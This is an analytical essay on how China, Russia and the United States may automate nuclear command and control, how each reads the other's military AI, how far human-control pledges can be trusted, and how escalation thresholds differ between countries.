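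The best-developed theory, from *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), is that a country's willingness to automate depends on how secure it thinks its nuclear forces are. A country that trusts its second-strike capability gains little from faster machines and takes on a risk of accidents. One that thinks an attack would destroy its missiles or cut off its leaders may accept that risk and automate early warning, target selection or even launch. In the theory's domestic version, a government that fears a coup automates its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people can run them.

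A theory based on political control predicts nearly the opposite about launch decisions. A party or single leader that holds power by keeping important decisions away from subordinates has even more reason to keep them away from machines, because it cannot threaten or dismiss a machine. Such a regime is likely to buy plenty of software that informs its leaders or carries out their orders, but refuse to let software authorise anything important.

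According to one theory, armed forces imitate the leading military, so a rival's automation should follow the American pattern a few years later. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes the journalist Ross Andersen's warning that any country putting AI into its command and control will push others to do the same, if only to keep their deterrents credible.

A leader who distrusts the officer corps has a reason to automate under the insecurity theory and a reason not to under the control theory. Much of the conflict disappears once the analyst divides a nuclear launch into steps: detecting an attack, interpreting the signals, recommending a response, authorising it, sending the order and guiding the missile. Such a leader might let machines send the order, because officers might refuse to, but keep the power to authorise it. Both superpowers automated the sending of orders.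 The Soviet Union had an automated network for broadcasting battle orders, and in 1968 the United States introduced a system that, once someone had started it, could keep transmitting emergency messages even if the command centres were destroyed.

| Theory | Where it predicts most automation | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecurity | Warning and launch, in states that doubt their second strike | A fearful state that hides its missiles better and leaves launch to people |
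| Control | Software that informs leaders or carries out their orders | A party-run state that lets a machine authorise nuclear use |
| Imitation | Wherever the United States has already automated | Important systems with no American model |

### China

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so its deterrent depends on being able to retaliate. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials fear that their forces would miss a fast, stealthy attack on their nuclear weapons. American officials worry more about a false alarm. A warning system that reacts to weaker evidence misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms, so the two fears lead to different settings. An American analyst who assumes that China has tuned its software mainly to avoid false alarms is projecting an American priority onto China.

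*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes what outsiders know about Chinese nuclear command. Official documents give principles and few details, so much of the picture comes from a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute. That report describes the kind of command structure the control theory predicts. In it, the Central Military Commission holds authority over nuclear weapons, and in a nuclear campaign its orders would most likely go straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations.

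China is thought to be building a network of long-range radars and early-warning satellites, and the theatre command posts would collect, analyse and pass on the data. These command posts have no say in a nuclear launch, but they could still shape what the leaders in Beijing believe is happening. If they used AI to sift the data, software would influence the launch decision even though nobody had delegated that decision to it.

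This matters more if China is moving towards launch on warning, which would leave its leaders little time to question the software. China's November 2025 arms control white paper lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities the country is building. The Pentagon expected China to hold much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A country preparing to launch on warning would do these things, but so would one that wanted time to move its mobile launchers out of their garrisons before an attack landed.

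None of the theories fully covers the PLA's hope that decision support will make up for weak officers. The control theory concerns officers' loyalty, but the PLA's complaint is about their competence. A leadership worried about competence might rely heavily on software in conventional headquarters while keeping nuclear release to itself. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that Chinese officials may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, because they publicly describe AI-supported decisions as potentially decisive and because Chinese military theory holds that scientific planning brings victory. This suspicion is inferred from texts, and other PLA authors have warned about commanders who see only what the software selects.

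Chinese academics have also discussed what to do if AI threatens the country's second strike. Saalman summarises a 2018 Tsinghua University report by two academics who feared that AI would weaken confidence in nuclear retaliation. They said that American work on tracking mobile launchers had already worried China and Russia. The remedies they suggested included strengthening silos and attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors. They did not propose automating the launch, although they feared that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI. They cannot speak for the Central Military Commission, but their list shows that a state that fears for its second strike could look for remedies other than automating the launch.

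The evidence for imitation is harder to interpret. American systems feature prominently in papers from many Chinese institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Science. Saalman notes that this research may help China either pursue similar capabilities or counter them. Jamming an American drone swarm, for example, requires studying it as closely as copying it would.

### Russia

Horowitz and colleagues used Perimeter as an example when they wrote about their insecurity theory, so the system can't also serve as an independent test of it. This holds even though Perimeter makes Russia look like the strongest case for the theory.

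A later weapon, the nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered underwater drone usually called Poseidon or Status-6, is somewhat better evidence. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. A Russian air force general had said in 2012 that the country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. American commanders were much less keen on uncrewed nuclear bombers. The US B-21 was reportedly going to be "optionally manned", but the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles said in 2016 that he wanted people on board, especially for nuclear missions.

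Calling Poseidon "autonomous" can mislead, though. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputed this, and Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. A person would still decide to launch it. But an analyst who asked only about the launch decision would miss the risk that Moscow might be unable to call the weapon back. At its reported top speed, Poseidon would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the waters between Greenland and Iceland. Governments might agree to stop fighting in that time, but radio works badly underwater, so a recall order might not reach it.

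Zatsepina quotes experts at a Russian Defence Ministry research centre who wrote in 2021 that decisions about strategic nuclear forces should definitely draw on AI analysis, with officials keeping the final say. Russian specialists still debate whether to automate parts of early warning and nuclear command. Russia therefore seems willing to automate how it detects an attack and delivers a weapon, but reluctant to automate authorisation while its leaders are alive. Imitation explains less, because although Russian officials worry about falling behind the United States and China in military AI, neither Poseidon nor Perimeter's automatic trigger had an American model.

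### The United States

The insecurity theory predicts that the United States, with its large submarine force, will see little need to automate nuclear decisions. Official policy is consistent with this prediction. Only the president can authorise nuclear use, and the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration issued no new review in 2025 and had not overturned the promise when Saalman wrote. The head of US Strategic Command repeated it to the Senate in March 2025.

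Some Americans who doubt that their forces are secure have reached the conclusion the theory predicts. In 2019 the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because new weapons left too little time to react. But a 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which raised the concern that AI and better sensors would expose American submarines, suggested considering missiles on road-mobile launchers instead of automating the response.

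Like the Tsinghua report, the Livermore paper points to a gap in the insecurity theory. A state that fears losing its missiles can harden them, hide them or build more, but these measures don't help if it fears that nobody will be alive to give the order. Its leaders then have to delegate in advance, and the control theory helps predict whether they will choose their commanders, as American presidents did, or a system like Perimeter, as Soviet leaders did.

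Together, the two theories predict that a state will automate launch most when its leaders expect an enemy to kill them and refuse to delegate to officers. China has the centralised control, so analysts should watch for signs that its leaders have come to fear that a first strike would kill them as well as destroy their missiles. This is a reason to look for a Chinese equivalent of Perimeter, not evidence that one exists. Three countries are also far too few to confirm a theory, particularly one adjusted to fit them.

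### Automating a threat to make it believable

A government might also automate its launch to frighten someone. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly with nuclear attack, since carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. An automated launch system might work in the same way, because a computer doesn't take into account that retaliation would be suicidal unless someone has programmed it to.

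Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. All participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used them. In some versions people would carry out the threat, and in others an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether they would support NATO using missiles or strike aircraft anyway.

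In the first experiment, each member of the public saw one of the two explicit threats. A sentence in each threat stressed whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the second experiment to make the test harder. In the third, members of Parliament (MPs) saw both explicit threats, in random order.

| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
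| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | About 12 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | Lower, by about 9 percentage points |
| Estimated risk of accidental launch | About 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether a person or a machine was in charge, yet they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The effect was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Making the threat explicit had a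 more consistent effect than automating it. In all three experiments, it raised both the perceived chance of nuclear use and the willingness to back down.

Participants in the scenario learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, an advantage automation would seldom have in a real crisis. A real government would struggle to prove this, because an automated launch system is largely software. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it from the car. In a 2026 article summarised in Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effect moderate and warn that countries may claim to have such a system when they don't.

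The experiments measured how the targets of a threat react, so they are not direct evidence of whether a Russian or Chinese leader would give up control to make one. They do identify a motive for giving up control, and a reason to distrust claims of having done so. If Moscow announced an automated launch system during a crisis, the announcement would be weak evidence that the system worked, because Moscow would have reason to make it either way. Silence would also prove little, since Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret even though this made it useless for frightening Washington.

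### How software could inherit a theory of deterrence

Even if people make every decision, their advisory software may contain assumptions about how the other side thinks. Zatsepina argues that this is a particular danger between Russia and the West, because they mean different things by deterrence. In English, to deter someone is to make them afraid to act by threatening a response. The Russian word, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to restraining or holding back, and it covers active steps to limit an opponent before and during a war. Russian doctrine combines nuclear weapons, conventional strikes, diplomacy and information operations to do this. A 2024 policy document says the enemy should remain uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation.

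Western analysts often miss the difference. According to the Russia specialists Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, Russian planners expected American restraint because a regional war on Russia's border would matter less to the United States than to Russia. Many Western analysts assumed instead that Russia was exploiting a "yield gap", in which its small nuclear weapons would force Washington, which had mostly large ones, to choose between overreacting and giving in. Kofman and Fink found no such reasoning in Russian strategy. If they are right, a model built on the yield gap would greatly overestimate how much new small American warheads would deter Moscow.

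Developers could build such an assumption into software when they choose its training data, label past events or decide which warning signs it looks for. Suppose that in a crisis Russia jams satellites and moves missiles to deter NATO. NATO software trained on Western exercises might classify these moves as the opening of an attack and recommend dispersing bombers. Russian software might then classify the dispersal as preparation for a first strike, even though both programs would be working as their developers intended.

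Zatsepina's argument is conceptual. She makes no claims about how Russia's nuclear decision-making uses AI, and nobody has shown that a deployed system behaves this way. Human analysts also misread rivals without software, as the Cold War estimates showed. Software could add speed, and its apparent objectivity, like that of the KGB's RYAN score, could make its assumptions harder to challenge.

Developers could test a warning program by giving it the same sequence of events twice, labelled once according to Western doctrine and once according to Russian doctrine. If its advice changed, officials would know that the advice depended on a theory of Russia as well as on the evidence.

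### What official promises establish

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a US State Department official, said the United States, Britain and France had all committed themselves to human control of nuclear weapons. He invited China and Russia to do the same (Thubron, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control their nuclear weapons*). That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation is from the White House, and an official Chinese summary used similar wording.

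*India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India told a United Nations debate in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made a fairly clear public statement to that effect. Russia would be a sixth on a looser standard, since its leaders have often said that AI will remain under human control. The total is sometimes given as seven, but that would require also counting Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Any such total combines a joint statement by two presidents, a speech to a UN committee and general remarks about AI, so an analyst should look at the individual statements.

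The same governments have avoided commitments that others drafted. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, a weak source, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the subject and that they objected to its vague language. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have renounced nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control. They did so at a UN conference that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted. Those states probably stayed away because the conference was reviewing a treaty that bans their weapons, so the boycott is weak evidence of their views on AI.

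The most recent understanding between Washington and Beijing is also the vaguest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

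China's state news agency, Xinhua, described the conversation differently. In its account, which Rediff quotes in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the quoted passage does not confirm it, because it does not mention military operations.

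These promises have some value, because a government that has made one in public would face a political backlash if it openly built a machine with launch authority, and other governments can quote the promise back to it. But they are weak evidence of what a rival has built. Suppose 90 per cent of governments that intend to keep people in charge would make such a promise, and so would 75 per cent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2. Both percentages are invented, but the second should be fairly high, because a government risks little by promising when nobody can inspect its software.

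### What "human control" leaves open

The American promise of 2022 sounds like the Biden-Xi statement but is broader. It covers the actions that inform the president's decision, such as warning and analysis, whereas the statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China could let software interpret its radar data and recommend a launch without violating the statement, as long as a person gave the order. An American analyst who knows the 2022 promise well may assume that Xi agreed to all of it.

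American officials also use different terms for different weapons. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its directive deliberately avoids mentioning a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of both the 2019 paper and the survey experiments, helped draft the directive while at the Pentagon. He argues that talk of a loop falsely implies that someone supervises a weapon continuously until impact. In 2023 a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for the same reason. American officials still use "human control" for nuclear weapons, however, and Saalman points out that the distinction becomes awkward for systems that can carry either kind of warhead.

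China has not defined "human control". In 2021 it told the UN that people must control "relevant weapon systems" and be able to suspend them at any time, without saying which systems were relevant. Its November 2025 white paper, published a year after the statement with Biden, returned to that general wording and added that the purpose is "to prevent unauthorized actions". To an American, human control suggests a person who can examine a machine's proposal and reject it. The Chinese text could also mean that weapons must never act without orders from above. A system that obeyed the Central Military Commission perfectly and gave junior officers no chance to object would satisfy that reading. The wording is too vague to show which meaning Chinese officials intend, and they may not have settled on one.

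Chinese analysts can make the same mistake about the United States. If they are used to hearing Beijing call for human control, they might take Washington's preference for the phrase "human judgment" as a sign that it plans to let weapons operate without human oversight. American officials say they chose the phrase because "control" would inaccurately describe many existing guided weapons.

A person can also be formally in control but have little influence. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems and shot down two friendly aircraft. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning. He put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported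 a malfunction. His screen had flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had only detected flashes of light. Promises of human control do not cover how a screen words its warnings. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that displaying what the sensor measured would make automation bias less likely, but would add a step for the operator.

An analyst would learn almost nothing about the PLA's target-ranking software from the Shenzhen understanding. Ranking a target is probably not a "major military operation", and an officer who approves a ranking every few seconds is still involved in each one. To judge how much the PLA has delegated, the analyst would need to know how much time officers get to check a ranking, how often they reject one, and whether the software proceeds if they don't respond.

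## Estimating how one's own AI programme looks to the rival

China plans its forces against the American AI programme that its leaders believe exists, which may differ a good deal from the real one. An American analyst who wants to predict China's reaction therefore has to estimate what Chinese officials think American AI is for. That is difficult for someone who works for the American government and finds its intentions obvious. Soviet commanders took thinly protected American missile silos as evidence of a planned first strike, though the Americans who built them had no such plan.

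An analyst can start by assessing the American programme using only what Beijing can see, such as speeches, budgets, contracts, wars and whatever its spies have probably obtained. This assessment leaves out secret safety rules and the knowledge that a promising project failed. The analyst can then compare it with what Chinese authors write.

### The New York Times investigation

Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. This was the main finding of a New York Times investigation published on 23 November 2026, as summarised in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and interviewed experts and former US officials for the investigation. China has about 620 warheads,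 according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed and more in storage.

The Taiwanese news site udn reports in *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保* that China's missile forces are watching US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal and has said it wants AI to improve its decisions. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, told udn that Beijing worries that the US could strike as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move.

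Chinese academics make a similar argument, according to *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026). They worry that AI-assisted surveillance could find launchers on land and at sea for long-range weapons to destroy, while AI also improves American missile defences. The two effects multiply, so modest improvements in each could matter a great deal. In an invented example, China has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them, and defences stop half of the rest, so five get through. If AI raised those figures to 97 and 80 per cent, the expected number would fall to 0.6. A Chinese planner might therefore worry about software that most Americans would consider a small upgrade.

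Other Chinese experts doubt the threat. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2020 article arguing that drones with conventional explosives cannot do much to a reinforced silo and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in a vast ocean. Some Chinese authors have expected AI to help keep the peace. According to Saalman, the 2018 Tsinghua University report that raised concerns about China's second strike also argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. An American analyst should therefore estimate how widely a fear is shared, and by whom, before calling it the Chinese view.

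### The 90-second scenario

The investigation cites two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, who wrote that if the United States built AI and other technologies into its nuclear decision-making, a process that traditionally takes 15 to 30 minutes could take 90 seconds or less. They were describing a hypothetical American system.

American officials describe something much less dramatic. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, wants AI to spot warning signs before a human analyst would, provide decision support and run war games quickly, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also said AI would not replace people in key decisions. Outside experts broadly agree, though some find this less reassuring than Correll does. Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology, told the New York Times that nobody was handing launch decisions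 to AI, but that it would shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch.

The same software could give an American president more time to think or help the United States attack first. If Chinese missiles were already on their way, the president would have at most about half an hour before they landed. Software that cut the analysis from ten minutes to one would leave nine more minutes for thinking. But if no missiles were in the air and an American satellite had just spotted a Chinese launcher on the road, the same software would help the United States attack before the launcher could hide again.

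Even then, a faster decision would not be enough. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and an American missile takes 15 minutes to reach it. Cutting the decision time from 20 minutes to 90 seconds would reduce the distance the launcher travels before the missile arrives from about 23 kilometres to 11. The United States would still have to track it continuously and steer the weapon in flight, or cover a large area with warheads. The 90-second figure is therefore frightening mainly to someone who already believes that American sensors can follow the launchers. La Nouvelle Tribune, a French-language news site, points out that the investigation does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones.

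### Projection, worst cases and accurate reading

The Chinese authors may be projecting, reasoning from a worst case, or reading American statements correctly. There is some evidence for each.

A Chinese reader of American commanders' statements would be right to conclude that the United States wants AI to help it fight a nuclear-armed enemy. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in October 2024 that AI provides "decision advantage" and that superiority in it allows "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. Correll has said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Strategic Command's job also includes choosing an adversary's strategic facilities as targets, as Saalman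 notes.

Cotton and Correll both promised in the same speeches to keep people in charge of decisions. Chinese planners have reason to take the boasts more seriously than the promises, because the United States is visibly paying for the capabilities and nobody can inspect the safeguards. Many Americans treat China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first in much the same way. A promise of human control also does not address the main Chinese fear, because a president could keep it while personally ordering a strike on China's launchers, using targets that software found.

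Some of the fear looks like worst-case reasoning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the New York Times that China has to assess whether, in extreme circumstances, the United States might rely on AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation. That is a sensible question for someone deciding how many missiles to build, because having too few could be disastrous, but officials are mistaken if they treat the extreme case as likely. CSET found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, which suggests that some make this mistake.

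It is harder to establish that Chinese analysts are projecting their own plans onto the United States. The Jamestown Foundation describes Chinese proposals for large numbers of cheap underwater drones that would wait at choke points and follow nuclear-armed submarines. PLA writers also want to shorten their own kill chains. People who hope to use AI this way will suspect that the Americans hope to as well, and they may be right.

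Saalman observes that Chinese academics draw heavily on Western writing about AI and nuclear weapons. An American think tank may warn that AI threatens China's second strike, a Chinese journal may cite the warning, and an American analyst may then quote the journal as independent evidence of Chinese fear. An analyst would trace where the two researchers got the 90-second figure to see which explanation fits it. A Pentagon source would suggest that they were reading American plans, while a match with the PLA's target for its own command system would suggest projection.

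### What Chinese authors took from the war in Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, gave Chinese authors better evidence than speeches did. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. Since late 2024 it has included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* cites reports that the system helped with targeting in a campaign that struck thousands of targets within days.

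Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) collects the reactions of named PLA researchers. In *PLA Daily*, Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Science argued that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to networks in which AI connects many sensors and weapons. Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology examined Maven and described AI at work throughout the process, from combining intelligence and ranking targets to planning routes, rather than at a single decision point.

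Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the academy, was less impressed by the algorithms. Kuang argued that the Americans could strike quickly because they had spent years recruiting human sources, collecting signals, mapping people's routines and rehearsing, and that even a powerful algorithm is of little use with outdated information. This is reassuring for China's nuclear forces because AI alone will not reveal their launchers, but alarming because American intelligence may have been gathering the necessary data for years. Kuang's argument also suggests cheaper defences than building more missiles, such as changing routines and feeding the sensors false data.

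The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Yuan cites the destruction of the Iranian leadership within hours to show AI's growing role in war. If China's leaders came to fear the same fate, they would have a motive to build something like Perimeter. Two PLA researchers, Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, drew a lesson about distributed command and backup decision centres, but they were writing about keeping a fighting force working after losses. Their article is therefore not evidence of a Chinese plan to delegate nuclear launch.

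Chinese authors also drew lessons about what to attack. In May 2026 a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security argued that AI's role in targeting was turning commercial cloud and data centres into physical targets. An American company running such a centre might consider it civilian property with a military customer. If China struck it in a war over Taiwan, Beijing might see a routine strike on American targeting, while Washington might see an attack on the civilian economy.

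The war gave Chinese observers reasons for confidence as well as fear. *150 Days of Iran War* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, says that Chinese analysts thought the war had exposed weaknesses in American military capabilities, wartime leadership and alliances, and that China may now feel more confident about taking a firm stance. Breaking Defense adds that the PLA writers mostly found support for ideas they already held. Their articles are therefore better evidence of what they believed before the war than of how much it changed their minds.

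### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a state does something to make itself safer, a rival sees it as a threat and responds, and the response makes the first state feel less safe. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. The dilemma is severe when the same equipment can be used for defence and attack, as military AI often can.

| American measure | How an American official might describe it | How it might look from Beijing |
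| --- | --- | --- |
| Faster analysis of warning data | More time for the president to think | Less time between finding a launcher and attacking it |
| Software that combines satellite, radar and signals data | A clearer picture for commanders | A way to hunt mobile launchers and submarines |
| Closer integration of conventional and nuclear forces | Stronger deterrence | A way to disarm China without using nuclear weapons |
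| AI-assisted missile defence | Protection against attack | A shield against the few missiles that survive a first strike |

Missile defence provides a precedent. Washington presented its system as protection against states such as North Korea, but the Clinton administration's 1999 plan aimed to stop up to 20 incoming missiles. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, points out that this was roughly the number of Chinese missiles able to reach the United States. China had roughly two dozen intercontinental missiles at the end of the Cold War and about eight dozen by 2021, and Wieninger thinks fear of American defences probably explains the increase.

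China has since built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* reports that on 6 July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile, probably a JL-2, which flew more than 7,200 kilometres. More silos give an attacker more targets, and submarines are hard to find, so both steps make sense for a country that fears a first strike. But they also increase the number of warheads that could hit American cities. UNN's *Beijing prepares for a possible nuclear "preemptive strike"* describes a Pentagon report that China is preparing to launch on warning of an attack, and says the change has intensified discussion in Washington of deploying more American nuclear forces. If Washington did so, Chinese researchers would have more evidence for their original fear.

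But AI cannot have started this cycle. Xi Jinping began expanding the nuclear force about ten years ago, long before Maven used a language model. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang (2026) argues in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the size of the force has depended since the 1960s on whom China's leaders regard as their main adversary. If so, they might have built many of the silos without any American progress in AI. The Pentagon also reported, without giving a reason, that China's warhead production slowed in 2024, and a slowdown does not fit a simple spiral of fear. AI is more likely to have strengthened an existing case for expansion, and it probably makes China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

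### How far to trust published fears

The New York Times investigation covers what researchers wrote and, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, includes no official statement from Beijing. Chinese leaders may not share the experts' way of thinking. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, writes that many Chinese nuclear experts use "strategic stability" roughly as Westerners do, to mean that each side can retaliate against the other. China's political leaders use it to describe the relationship as a whole, above all American acceptance of the legitimacy of their political system. An American promise not to use AI against mobile launchers might therefore satisfy the experts but do little to reassure the leaders who control the weapons.

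Researchers may also have reasons to exaggerate. Someone who works on decoys or missiles that evade defences can make a better case for funding if American AI looks formidable, just as American officers can if China's does. A Chinese author might also stress the danger to put diplomatic pressure on Washington. Judging whether an author is exaggerating takes details about the author and audience that a newspaper has little room for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* makes this point about an earlier report on Chinese nuclear ambitions.

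A reporter who looks for Chinese writing about AI and nuclear weapons will mostly find authors who think the subject is important, so a review of 100 studies cannot show how common the fear is in the PLA. But the review does make ignorance seem an even less likely explanation for RAND's finding that technical journals don't discuss escalation.

Spending would be better evidence, especially spending that makes little sense without the fear. Large orders for decoy launchers, or for equipment to blind the satellites that look for launchers, would be stronger evidence than new silos, which China might want for several reasons. It would also be stronger evidence if a Chinese official raised the issue in private, where there is no public to impress, although the official might still exaggerate to win a concession. udn reports that there have been no formal talks on AI in nuclear decisions since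 Biden and Xi's statement in 2024. But Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. American negotiators could use it to ask which American systems worry China most, and compare the answer with the assessment their own analysts wrote from Beijing's point of view.

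## Estimating the point at which a rival would escalate or launch

Chinese leaders' beliefs about American AI would matter most in a crisis, when they had to decide whether to escalate. Outsiders cannot observe the threshold at which they would escalate, and the leaders may not know it themselves until they reach it. Analysts can still identify the factors it depends on and estimate each one separately. This shows them where an assumption drawn from their own country would change the forecast.

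### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's contest in risk

The best-known escalation ladder is a 44-rung version that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, published in 1965. Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups. They begin with manoeuvring short of a crisis, pass through "traditional", "intense" and "bizarre" crises, and end with attacks on the superpowers' homelands, first as a demonstration, then against military targets and finally against civilians.

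The Hudson Institute, which Kahn co-founded, has collected passages from his books. In one, he calls his escalation ladder "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options, and stresses that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war and none is inevitable. Kahn thought the clearest line on the ladder was between using nuclear weapons and not using them, because it was easy to define and understand. He thought two or three uses would weaken that line, and expected uncontrolled escalation to be more likely after the second or third use than after the first. An analyst who forecasts only when a rival would first use a nuclear weapon therefore omits the more dangerous period that follows.

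Thomas Schelling gave chance a larger role than an escalation ladder does, since a ladder makes every step look like a decision. In his account of brinkmanship, neither government would deliberately start a nuclear war over an island, but each can do things that make one more likely, such as sending warships into the same strait, and hope the other backs down first. Leaders can end up in a war this way without ever reaching a point at which they meant to start one.

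How much risk of war a government will accept depends on what it would lose by backing down and what it would lose in a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would lose 10 units by backing down and 100 in a war. If standing firm carries a 15 per cent chance of war, the expected loss is 15, so the government should back down. If it would lose 30 by backing down, it should stand firm. An American analyst who assumed that Beijing cared about Taiwan about as much as Washington does might use 10 instead of the correct 30. The analyst would then expect China to give way, when in fact both countries would face a 15 per cent chance of war.

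### Why the rungs differ between countries

Russian strategists have adapted Kahn's escalation ladder. Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, cut it to 10 rungs in a 2018 book, according to the NATO Defense College. Jamestown Foundation's *Assessing the Risks of Nuclear Confrontation Over Ukraine (Part One)* describes a later Russian version with 17 stages, in which nuclear war is the twelfth. That version apparently comes from a 2021 book by Kokoshin and several co-authors.

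The actions a country places on its escalation ladder matter more than the number of rungs. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a major Chinese text on missile warfare, includes a proposal to deter an enemy by launching an ICBM with a non-nuclear warhead. NSI (2024), an American research firm, describes such ideas as potentially reckless and attributes them to Chinese confidence that a crisis will stay below the nuclear threshold. A Chinese planner might place this launch safely below nuclear use, but American satellites and radars would detect an ICBM without being able to tell what its warhead contained.

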